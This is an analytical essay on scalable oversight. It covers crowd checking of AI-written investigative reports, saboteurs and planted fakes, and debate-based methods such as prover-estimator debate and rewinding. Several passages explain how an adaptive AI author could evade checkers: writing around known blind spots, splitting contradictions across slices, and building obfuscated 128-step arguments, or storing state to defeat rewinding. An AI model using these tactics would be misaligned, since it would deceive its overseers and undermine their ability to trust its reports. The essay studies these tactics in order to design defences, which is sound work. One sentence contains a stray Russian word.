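- *Planted material.* An outsider publishes fakes, and an honest AI agent and honest checkers take them for real.
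- *An adaptive author.* Whoever writes the report, human or AI, learns which faults the checkers catch and writes around them.

Premise 5 covers only planted material and adaptive authors, but a hostile checker can do the same damage. Investigators who work with crowds have encountered all three.

### An attack on a crowd of puzzle solvers

In 2011 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $50,000 to the first team that could piece together five shredded documents and answer questions about them. A team from the University of California, San Diego, put the pieces on a shared virtual board where almost anyone could move them. The team started two weeks late, solved three puzzles in four days and reached as high as second place.

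The crowd was good at repairing accidental damage. On the third puzzle, when someone broke a correct link between two pieces, others restored it within two minutes 79% of the time and within an hour 94% of the time.

Then members of a rival team attacked the fourth puzzle, on which 342 people had by then spent 38 hours and 39,299 moves. One attacker undid their progress in under an hour with 416 moves. The attacker first scattered the assembled pieces, then piled pieces on top of one another when others began to repair the damage. The organisers took the board offline for 12 hours, restored a saved copy and blocked the attacker's accounts. More attacks followed under other names, and after the largest, the board was down for another eight hours. Judging by the logs, only two people appear to have been behind all eight attacking accounts.

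Recovery was hard partly because breaking links takes much less work than making them. In one small attack, a single person broke 88 correct links in 133 seconds. Sixteen people then needed 628 moves and about eight times as much labour to restore 86 of them. Recovery was harder when attackers piled up the pieces than when they scattered them, because people had to unstack the pieces before looking for matches. Attackers were also hard to identify, because honest participants who rushed to repair the damage made many fast moves too.

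The organisers could restore the pieces from a backup, but the crowd did not regain its momentum. Almost everyone who had worked on the fourth puzzle came back at least once, but nobody new joined, and the crowd took about ten times as long as before to recover from a setback. The team completed only about a tenth of that puzzle in the remaining two weeks and finished sixth. The attacks may not explain all of the slow progress, because this was a single event with nothing to compare it to, and the fourth puzzle was twice the size of the third.

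A newspaper's novices would be less exposed to sabotage, because a novice who judges a separate part of the material can't undo anyone else's work. But the sabotage would be harder to notice, because a saboteur's "no problem found" looks exactly like an honest one, whereas everyone could see the scattered pieces.

### Junk links and fake news clips

The investigative journalist who later took part in OSINT Research Studios had helped appeal for pictures of the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, mostly to an investigation group's Twitter followers. He told Mukhopadhyay and colleagues that the investigators received a lot of "junk links", which he thought were probably sent to slow them down. They opened links to unfamiliar platforms on virtual machines, which keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. He didn't have these worries about the students, because they were known and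 accountable to their university.

Bellingcat made a similar appeal. It kept the public's submissions in a separate part of its spreadsheet from the items it had vetted, according to GIJN's *How Open Source Experts Identified the US Capitol Rioters*. It had confirmed 260 items, with another 250 files waiting. This separation keeps junk out of the evidence, but someone still has to check the submissions. Bellingcat also saved material before checking it. One researcher saw a rioter's Facebook account disappear while he was viewing it, but he had already copied much of its content. An archived copy preserves what somebody posted even if they later delete or change it, but it doesn't show that the post was true.

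CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) describes a pro-Russian campaign that sent emails and social media messages to more than 800 organisations, asking them to verify fabricated videos, screenshots and graffiti. The senders apparently wanted to use up journalists' time, or to get more attention for the fakes by having fact-checkers debunk them. They also spread the fakes through Telegram, X and their own websites, so that each would seem to come from many places. A novice looking for a second source would find several, all from the same people. Sources count as independent only if someone has traced each one to a different origin.

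The campaign threatens premise 4 (the expert's time) as well as premise 5, and exposing it didn't stop it. CheckFirst reported in a September 2024 update that the operators had carried on and moved into fake TikTok videos and AI-generated content. Smirnova and Meyer (2026), in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, count 141 videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026 that very probably belong to the same campaign.

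Recognizing the campaign does help. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that its effect on fact-checkers in Southeast Europe has fallen considerably because they know about it and have better digital security. In its third report, CheckFirst advises journalists to point out the wider campaign when they discuss one of its fakes. Dividing the work suits this kind of threat, since an expert can write one set of instructions on the campaign's forged logos for every novice to use. But someone first has to see many of the fakes side by side, because thirty novices with one fake each might never notice that the fakes had anything in common.

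### Ordinary errors and chosen ones

A newspaper would naturally test its novices on old reports and count the faults they miss. The result is an average over whatever faults those reports happened to contain. Suppose 95% of them are wrong dates, names and figures, of which the novices miss 10%, and 5% are real quotations cut so as to change their meaning, of which the novices miss 80%. These figures are invented. The overall miss rate is

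0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 80% = 13.5%.

An author who knows about the weakness and uses only cropped quotations will get 80% of them past a novice. The average miss rate hardly reflects this, since it would rise by only one point, to 14.5%, even if novices missed every cropped quotation. Reporting the miss rate separately for each type of fault would be better, although an expert can only test for types that somebody has thought of.

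In the paid-rater experiments of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, delegation helped with web searches but did not improve deception detection.

Training a model on the reports that passed can have the same effect. Suppose its next reports contain the same mix of faults as the reports that passed. Cropped quotations were 5% of the original faults but 30% of those that passed. Under this assumption, the novices will miss 31% of the faults after one round of training, 64% after two and 77% after three. They may also raise fewer flags each time, because the model makes fewer of the mistakes they can catch, so the reports would seem to an editor to be improving.

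Hostile checkers can concentrate their damage in the same way. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,750 people rating 20,000 notes, using the algorithm behind Community Notes, a system on X in which users write and rate corrections to posts. Some of the simulated raters were hostile and marked down only the helpful notes that had a particular bias, such as a political leaning. When hostile raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they had targeted, while other notes did as well as before. Hostile raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes if they made up between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were and which notes those raters chose to rate. Even without hostile raters, the algorithm left 30–40% of helpful notes unpublished.

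### What 20 spot checks can find

A specialist without time to recheck everything can inspect a random sample. Suppose the novices have passed 200 slices and the specialist inspects 20 of them. If one slice is bad, the probability that it is in the sample is 20/200, or 10%. If ten are bad, the sample misses them all only if its 20 slices all come from the 190 good ones. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* slices from *n*, the probability of that is

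C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.34,

so the specialist reaches at least one bad slice about 66% of the time. To raise this to 95%, the specialist would have to inspect 51 slices. Reaching a single bad slice with the same probability would take 190.

The specialist must also recognise the fault. The last two columns use invented miss rates, one for ordinary faults and one for a highly deceptive kind.

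| Bad slices among 200 | Sample contains at least one | Specialist catches one, missing 20% of faults | Specialist catches one, missing 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 66% | 57% | 18% |

Spot checks can therefore show whether a report is generally poor, but they are unlikely to catch a single well-chosen lie. Over many reports, the chance of catching one rises. An agent that put one fabrication into each 200-slice report would have a 90% chance of being caught within 22 reports, if the specialist recognised every fabrication in the sample. That might deter a freelance journalist with a reputation to lose, but a report that blamed the wrong army could do harm before the agent was caught.

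The specialist could instead spend 12 of the 20 inspections on the claims the conclusion depends on and choose the other eight at random. This would reach every fault among those 12 claims, but any given fault elsewhere only 4% of the time. An adaptive author could respond by making sure the 12 claims were true and omitting the southern battery, which appears in no slice.

Open-source investigators document their methods, so forgers can read them. A newspaper can still publish how it checks claims while keeping secret which ones a specialist will inspect. At an hour each, 20 inspections take the specialist half a working week.

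### Saboteurs among the novices

A saboteur who can choose which slices to judge will choose the one that matters. The newspaper can prevent this by assigning slices at random and keeping the assignments secret. Suppose three of its 30 novices are saboteurs and three randomly chosen novices check each claim. As in the earlier example, the report has 180 sound claims and 20 faulty ones, and honest novices independently miss 20% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound claims.

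| Rule for flagging a claim | Faults missed, no saboteurs | Faults missed if saboteurs pass everything | Claims to recheck, no saboteurs | Claims to recheck if saboteurs flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 0.8% | 2.0% | 46 | 89 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 18.8% | 19 | 27 |

The saboteurs would control all three verdicts on a claim only once in 4,060 assignments. They can let very few faults through under the any-flag rule, but they can almost double the specialist's work. Majority rule limits the extra work but lets more faults pass. Saboteurs who flag everything are easy to spot, since an honest novice would flag only two or three of 20 claims, but one who passes one important falsehood and judges everything else honestly is nearly undetectable.

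Random assignment costs almost no money, but it separates related claims, so novices either lose context or have to read more of the report. Assignments are also hard to keep secret among people who talk to each other. And random assignment doesn't protect against planted material, which can fool honest novices no matter who is assigned to check it.

The method of combining verdicts matters more as the number of saboteurs grows. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until saboteurs made up around 35% of the pool, although their results varied more between runs as the number of saboteurs grew. A weighted majority vote did worst, and at about 30% saboteurs it became less accurate than a simple majority vote.

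Removing people who often disagree with the outcome works only while saboteurs are rare. Community Notes filters raters this way. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the filter failed when about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, because they had shifted the outcome that the filter uses to judge them.

The expert can avoid this problem by checking a few items personally. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that this can work even if most of the raters are colluding and know exactly how the honest ones behave. Each rater gets a random selection of items. Honest raters roughly agree about which items are good, so their ratings form one large cluster. If a third of the raters are honest, there can be at most three separate clusters of that size, and the expert keeps the one that best matches a few of their own ratings. When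 honest raters are in the minority, the expert's ratings are essential because saboteurs could copy the honest pattern but swap which items are rated good, and the expert couldn't tell the two groups apart from the crowd's ratings alone.

The number of ratings the expert needs doesn't grow with the number of items, as premise 4 requires. But the proof guarantees only the average quality of the accepted items. If the newspaper tolerates a 5% loss of quality, ten completely false claims could remain among 200 accepted ones. Halving the tolerance requires about four times as many ratings from the expert and 16 times as many from each rater. The proof also assumes that honest raters make independent errors, so it doesn't cover a fake that fools all of them.

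### Planted test items

Another defence is to mix in gold questions, which are slices whose answers the expert already knows. A novice who is careless or passes everything will soon fail some of them. Adding two gold questions to each novice's 20 slices would increase the load by 10%. With 30 novices, that makes 60 gold questions in total, so if the expert writes only ten, six people will see each one.

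Reusing test questions makes them recognisable. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that lets workers pool information through a server and work out which questions are probably tests. The plug-in worked even against tests that were randomised or generated by a program. Using data from a real crowdsourcing platform, they found that workers who used it spent more time on the suspected tests but didn't neglect the other questions, so their work improved overall. Those workers wanted to get paid, but saboteurs with the same tool could answer the tests correctly and lie about the rest.

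Writing 60 different tests would solve the reuse problem, but at half an hour each they would take the expert 30 hours, which is more time than the 20 spot checks take. Even then, a saboteur who cares about only one claim can answer every test honestly and still approve that claim. Tests are better at revealing what honest novices miss. If a specialist discovers that cropped quotations have been getting through, a few new tests will show which novices can catch them.

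### Overlapping slices and outside evidence

An author who knows how the expert divides a report can put two contradictory claims in different slices, like the northern guns' position and the time of their river crossing. The expert can make this harder by giving the full set of claims to several groups of novices and dividing it differently for each group. Suppose each novice gets 20 of 200 claims at random. Two particular claims go to the same novice 9.5% of the time. With three groups and a new random division for each, at least one novice sees both claims 26% of the time. This takes three times the labour of a single check.

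Grouping the claims by subject would work much better here, because a novice with every claim about the northern guns would see both contradictory claims. But an author can predict those groups and split a contradiction across two subjects, and a saboteur assigned a subject could corrupt all of it. One compromise is to have one group check claims by subject and another check them in a random shuffle. Overlap still can't reveal planted material if all the slices rely on the same fake.

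Investigators protect themselves against planted material mainly by comparing claims with evidence that the author doesn't control, and this also works against an author who adapts to the checks. An AI agent can learn to write a convincing sentence about where the guns were on Tuesday, but it can't change an image in a satellite company's archive. The novices have to find the image themselves, because an agent that supplies the evidence can choose what they see. The agent should also save a copy of each source when it first uses it, so that nobody can later alter a page to match the report.

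This defence probably takes more of novices' time than any other, since finding a source takes longer than reading one that comes with the claim. It can also fail, because a saboteur can lie undetected about what the archive contains unless someone else looks too, and a well-funded forger can plant several sources that appear independent. Some claims, such as what a commander intended, have no outside record. A satellite image also cannot settle an *obfuscated argument*, a long chain of reasoning with an error that nobody can locate.

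## False arguments whose error is hard to locate

Someone with the right material, such as the nurse's whole interview or a timeline of the guns' movements, could have spotted most of the faults in the hospital report. But an author can build an argument whose fault even a specialist with all the material can't find. Researchers encountered such arguments while testing debate, a method of overseeing AI.

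### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI models defend different answers to a question in front of a human judge, whose verdict decides which model is rewarded. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the models keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns one small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program.

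1. The first model writes the code. The second claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first model traces the function step by step to defend the value.
3. The second objects to a single step, in which the code calls a function from a library.
4. The first cites the library's documentation.
5. The second replies that the production system runs a different version of the library.

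The judge now only has to look up which version is installed. This should work much better than random spot checks, because an opponent with a motive to find the fault has chosen the part to check. At the newspaper, a second agent could argue that the southern army shelled the hospital and point the editor to the river crossing.

This works only if one of the models argues for the truth and can find the flaw in the other's case. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this condition unrealistic and point out that the original proposal already depended on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

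*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials in which people debated and judged physics problems. The researchers found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. In one tactic, a debater made only true claims that together gave a false impression, much like the four true claims about the northern guns. The researchers therefore let the honest debater dispute whether the claims supported the answer at all. Workers from the crowdsourcing site Positly often judged badly, so the researchers accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments.

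### One false step among 128

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody had found. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. At least one of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one would be able to factor RSA-2048.

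The same trick works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false: the второй if A is true, and the first if A is false. To defend either statement, call it S, the debater picks a new, equally uncertain statement B and argues "if B, then S" and "if it is true that B implies S, then S". If S is true, both of these are true. If S is false, exactly one is false: the first if B is true, and the second if B is false. Doing this for every statement doubles the number of steps each round and still leaves exactly one false.

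After seven rounds, the argument has 128 steps. Its conclusion is certainly false, but an opponent who can't settle any of the coin-flip statements can only say that each step has a 127/128 (99.2%) chance of being true.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether an argument is one of these or an honest one with 128 true steps, and initially thinks both are equally likely. The judge checks some steps at random, makes no mistakes and finds no false steps.

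| Steps checked | Chance that the check would have reached a false step | Chance that the argument is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8% | 52% |
| 64 | 50% | 67% |
| 122 | 95.3% | 95.5% |

The judge learns almost nothing from finding ten steps correct. Multiplying the 128 probabilities doesn't help either. The product is low, at 37%, but an honest argument gets the same figure if a dishonest opponent claims that each of its steps has a 0.8% chance of being wrong.

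The physics debates had similar numbers. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already contained about 30 statements. In their largest disagreement about any final statement, the debaters put its probability at roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

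### Why extra checkers don't help

Suppose shell fragments at the hospital come from a type of shell that only the southern army uses, but the AI agent argues that no southern gun fired that afternoon. It divides the southern front into 128 stretches and claims, for each one, that no gun fired from there. The satellite images are hours apart, so a checker can say at most that there is no sign of a gun in a given stretch.

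Three novices would pass the false claim as readily as the other 127 claims, and so would thirty novices or an artillery specialist. Requiring only one flag wouldn't help. If each novice wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, assigning one novice to each claim will produce about six flags, and the false claim is no more likely to get one than any other. A rule for combining verdicts can use only the information in them, and none of these verdicts contains any about where the gun was.

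One competent checker who watches the nurse's whole interview can settle the question, so adding checkers raises the chance that someone notices the problem. More context also helps. But in the artillery example, every checker could read the whole report and still not know which part to object to.

Extra people would help if they could settle each step by checking a record. Thirty novices could then check 128 steps by taking four or five each. But debaters write out only the disputed part of the argument, and the full argument doubles in length with every round. After 20 rounds it would have more than a million steps. The judge could require the author to write out the whole argument in steps that people can check, but that limits oversight to arguments short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this is a serious restriction because the version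 of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

The newspaper is in a better position than most overseers because its report is written out and many of the claims can be checked against outside records. An editor would probably also reject the artillery argument, since poor images are weak evidence that no gun fired and the fragments are strong evidence that one did. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to defeat a real debate either, for much the same reason. But in their physics problems, they saw no sign that would reveal which arguments were dishonest. They hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so the trials show that people can build such arguments but not how often they would fool an independent expert.

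Iterated amplification has the same weakness, because it may split a question into parts that the model can't answer. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws together would make its conclusion wrong.

### Three replies

Researchers have since proposed several ways to avoid the problem, or to do without debate altogether. Each of the three below comes with a mathematical proof, but they give people very different roles.

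| Method | Who answers | What people judge | What the proof guarantees | If people err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | One AI model splits the problem and another estimates probabilities | One small claim at the end | On average, correct answers earn more reward | The proof treats their verdicts as the truth |
| Rewinding | One AI model, which a program can return to an earlier state | A random sample of the judgements behind the answer | A wrong answer passes at most a third of the time, or less with repetition | Consistent errors go unnoticed, and random ones can sink a correct answer |
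| Human–LLM deliberation | One AI model | Every check | A false claim passes with at most a chosen probability | The calculation allows for it, if somebody can put a limit on the errors |

### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary debate, the opponent loses if it can't point to the flaw in an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues shift that burden to the model making the argument, the *prover*. Its opponent, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true.

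1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The prover earns a reward if these new figures bear out what it said about the old one, and loses if they point the other way.
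4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the models repeat steps 2 and 3 with it, starting from the estimator's figure for that subclaim.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining small claim, and that verdict replaces the estimator's figures.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten more subclaims in the next round, the estimator will be off by about one point. The prover gets very little reward from such small errors, so it no longer benefits from obfuscation.

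However, an estimator can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving many of its subclaims slightly low probabilities. The proof therefore guarantees a reward to an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 128 steps that must all be true, a doubt of 1/128 about each step can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 128.

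A correct but unstable argument will usually lose. This errs on the side of safety, but it would rule out many investigations, because they often depend on one photograph or timestamp. Mathematical proofs are fragile in the same way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling them with software that checks every step. The honest prover must also know whether its own subclaims are true.

The protection against false arguments doesn't require stability, but it has other limits. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on a procedure that needs the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator another way. The estimator's computing needs also grow about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover can only split a claim into a few parts at a time. Finally, the guarantee is an average over many questions, which could help developers train a model to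 be truthful but wouldn't let an editor determine whether a particular report is right.

The proof uses human judgement as the standard of truth, so a mistake that people make consistently becomes part of the "correct" answer. If most people misread a certain kind of crater, training will reward models for misreading it too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work.

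### Rewinding

Chen and colleagues removed the second model, but this gave the verifier much more work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduced that work by rewinding the model between questions. A program can save a model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask another, which is impossible with a human witness. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

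Their method applies to an answer that a model computes from many human judgements, such as verdicts on thousands of passages in a company's records. The model commits to a full list of those judgements and to the calculation based on them. A program then questions the model to test whether the calculation follows from the list, returning the model to the same earlier state before each question. The program also picks some of the listed judgements at random and asks people to make the same judgements themselves. If any of their answers differs from the list, the program rejects the result.

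The method requires a *robust* answer, one that doesn't change when a small share of the judgements changes. If an answer can withstand changes to 5% of the judgements, a wrong answer must rest on more than 5% false ones, so a random sample has a good chance of including one. By the formula in the proof, checking 36 judgements with humans lets a wrong answer through at most a third of the time, even if the full list has a million entries. Repeating the check three times, for a total of 108 human judgements, lowers this to under 4%.

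This doesn't solve the problem of the 128 steps, because one false step changes that conclusion and the formula would therefore require people to check all of them. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can be efficient for every calculation, because some answers depend on every judgement. Rewinding is thus a way to check, with little effort, the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano already thought people could trust.

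In a first experiment, the "human" was an image classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the answer was a majority vote over up to 67 million guesses. The verifier needed only about 76 of them to reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to less than one in a trillion. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the vote was robust, and they acknowledge that for a simple majority the verifier could have sampled the guesses without any AI. The guarantee also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the program doesn't rewind, as an AI agent might by writing to a file or posting on a website.

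The proof assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose instead that a reviewer contradicts 5% of correct judgements at random. A correct answer would survive 36 checks only 16% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent reviewers, a safeguard that Chen and colleagues mention, would raise this to 77%, but it wouldn't help with errors that reviewers share.

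### Human–LLM deliberation

The third proposal allows for human error from the start. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a person who questions a language model about a claim and carries out every check personally. One failed check is enough to reject the claim. The person accepts it only after a certain number of successful checks, which depends on two limits:

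- *q*, the highest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly;
- *w*, the highest probability that the person carries out a check wrongly.

A check is certain to catch a false claim only if it exposes the fault and the person does it right. The probability that a false claim passes is therefore at most

1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*).

Multiplying this figure over successive checks gives an upper limit on the probability of accepting a false claim. The limit applies even if the model adapts its answers to the conversation, but only if *q* and *w* hold at every check.

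Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. An organiser lists all 100 requirements the schedule must meet. For each check, the organiser draws one at random and compares the schedule's entries with the records. If one requirement fails, each draw has a 1% chance of finding it, so *q* is 99%. If the organiser makes mistakes up to 10% of the time, a false claim passes each check with a probability of up to 99.1%. It would then take 332 checks to bring the chance of a false claim passing all of them down to 5%. A sound schedule might be rejected over that many checks, because a single mistake could be enough to reject it. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker.

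Small checks work much better when each one can expose a fault anywhere in the whole. To test whether a large table of numbers is the product of two others, a person can add up a random selection of its columns and compare the totals with those the original tables imply. This exposes even a single wrong entry at least half the time. Under assumptions about human accuracy that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration, five such checks let a false result through at most 3.3% of the time, compared with up to 6.2% for multiplying the tables in full. Nobody has an equivalent check for a report about a shelling. Checking a random step of the 128-step argument has only a 1 in 128 chance of exposing the fault, and no chance if no record can settle the faulty step.

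The model must also give usable answers, or a sound claim may fail. Zhang and colleagues tested their general idea with AI models in both roles, but without the fixed checks the proof requires. On very hard exam questions, one pair's verifier accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. If a checker doesn't understand the subject, an answer that survives questioning may be no more likely to be true than one that doesn't.

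### Whether anyone has measured the two limits

Zhang and colleagues write that the limits on human error "remain to be measured", and no existing crowd study seems to provide either figure. Ought's film-review experiment is probably the closest, but it measured average performance on claims that Ought's staff selected. The crowds in the first geolocation experiments worked from accurate diagrams, not ones designed to mislead them.

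Because the AI may choose the checks that people do badly, *w* has to be at least as high as their error rate on those checks, not just their average error rate. If novices miss 80% of cropped quotations, *w* has to be at least 80%, however rarely they miss other faults. It also has to cover true answers worded so that the check is easier to get wrong.

The other limit, *q*, can sometimes be calculated from the structure of the task, as it can for the schedule. This calculation requires a complete list of everything that could be wrong. A list drawn from the newspaper's report would leave out the southern battery, so the newspaper couldn't calculate *q* this way.

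Zhang and colleagues suggest randomly assigning people to review a claim all at once, in small checks with fixed evidence, or in small checks with evidence on request. Each group would have the same total time, and researchers would record every check separately. Even for one type of check, people would need to complete 299 in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that they get it wrong no more than 1% of the time. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with an AI that is trying to make people fail.
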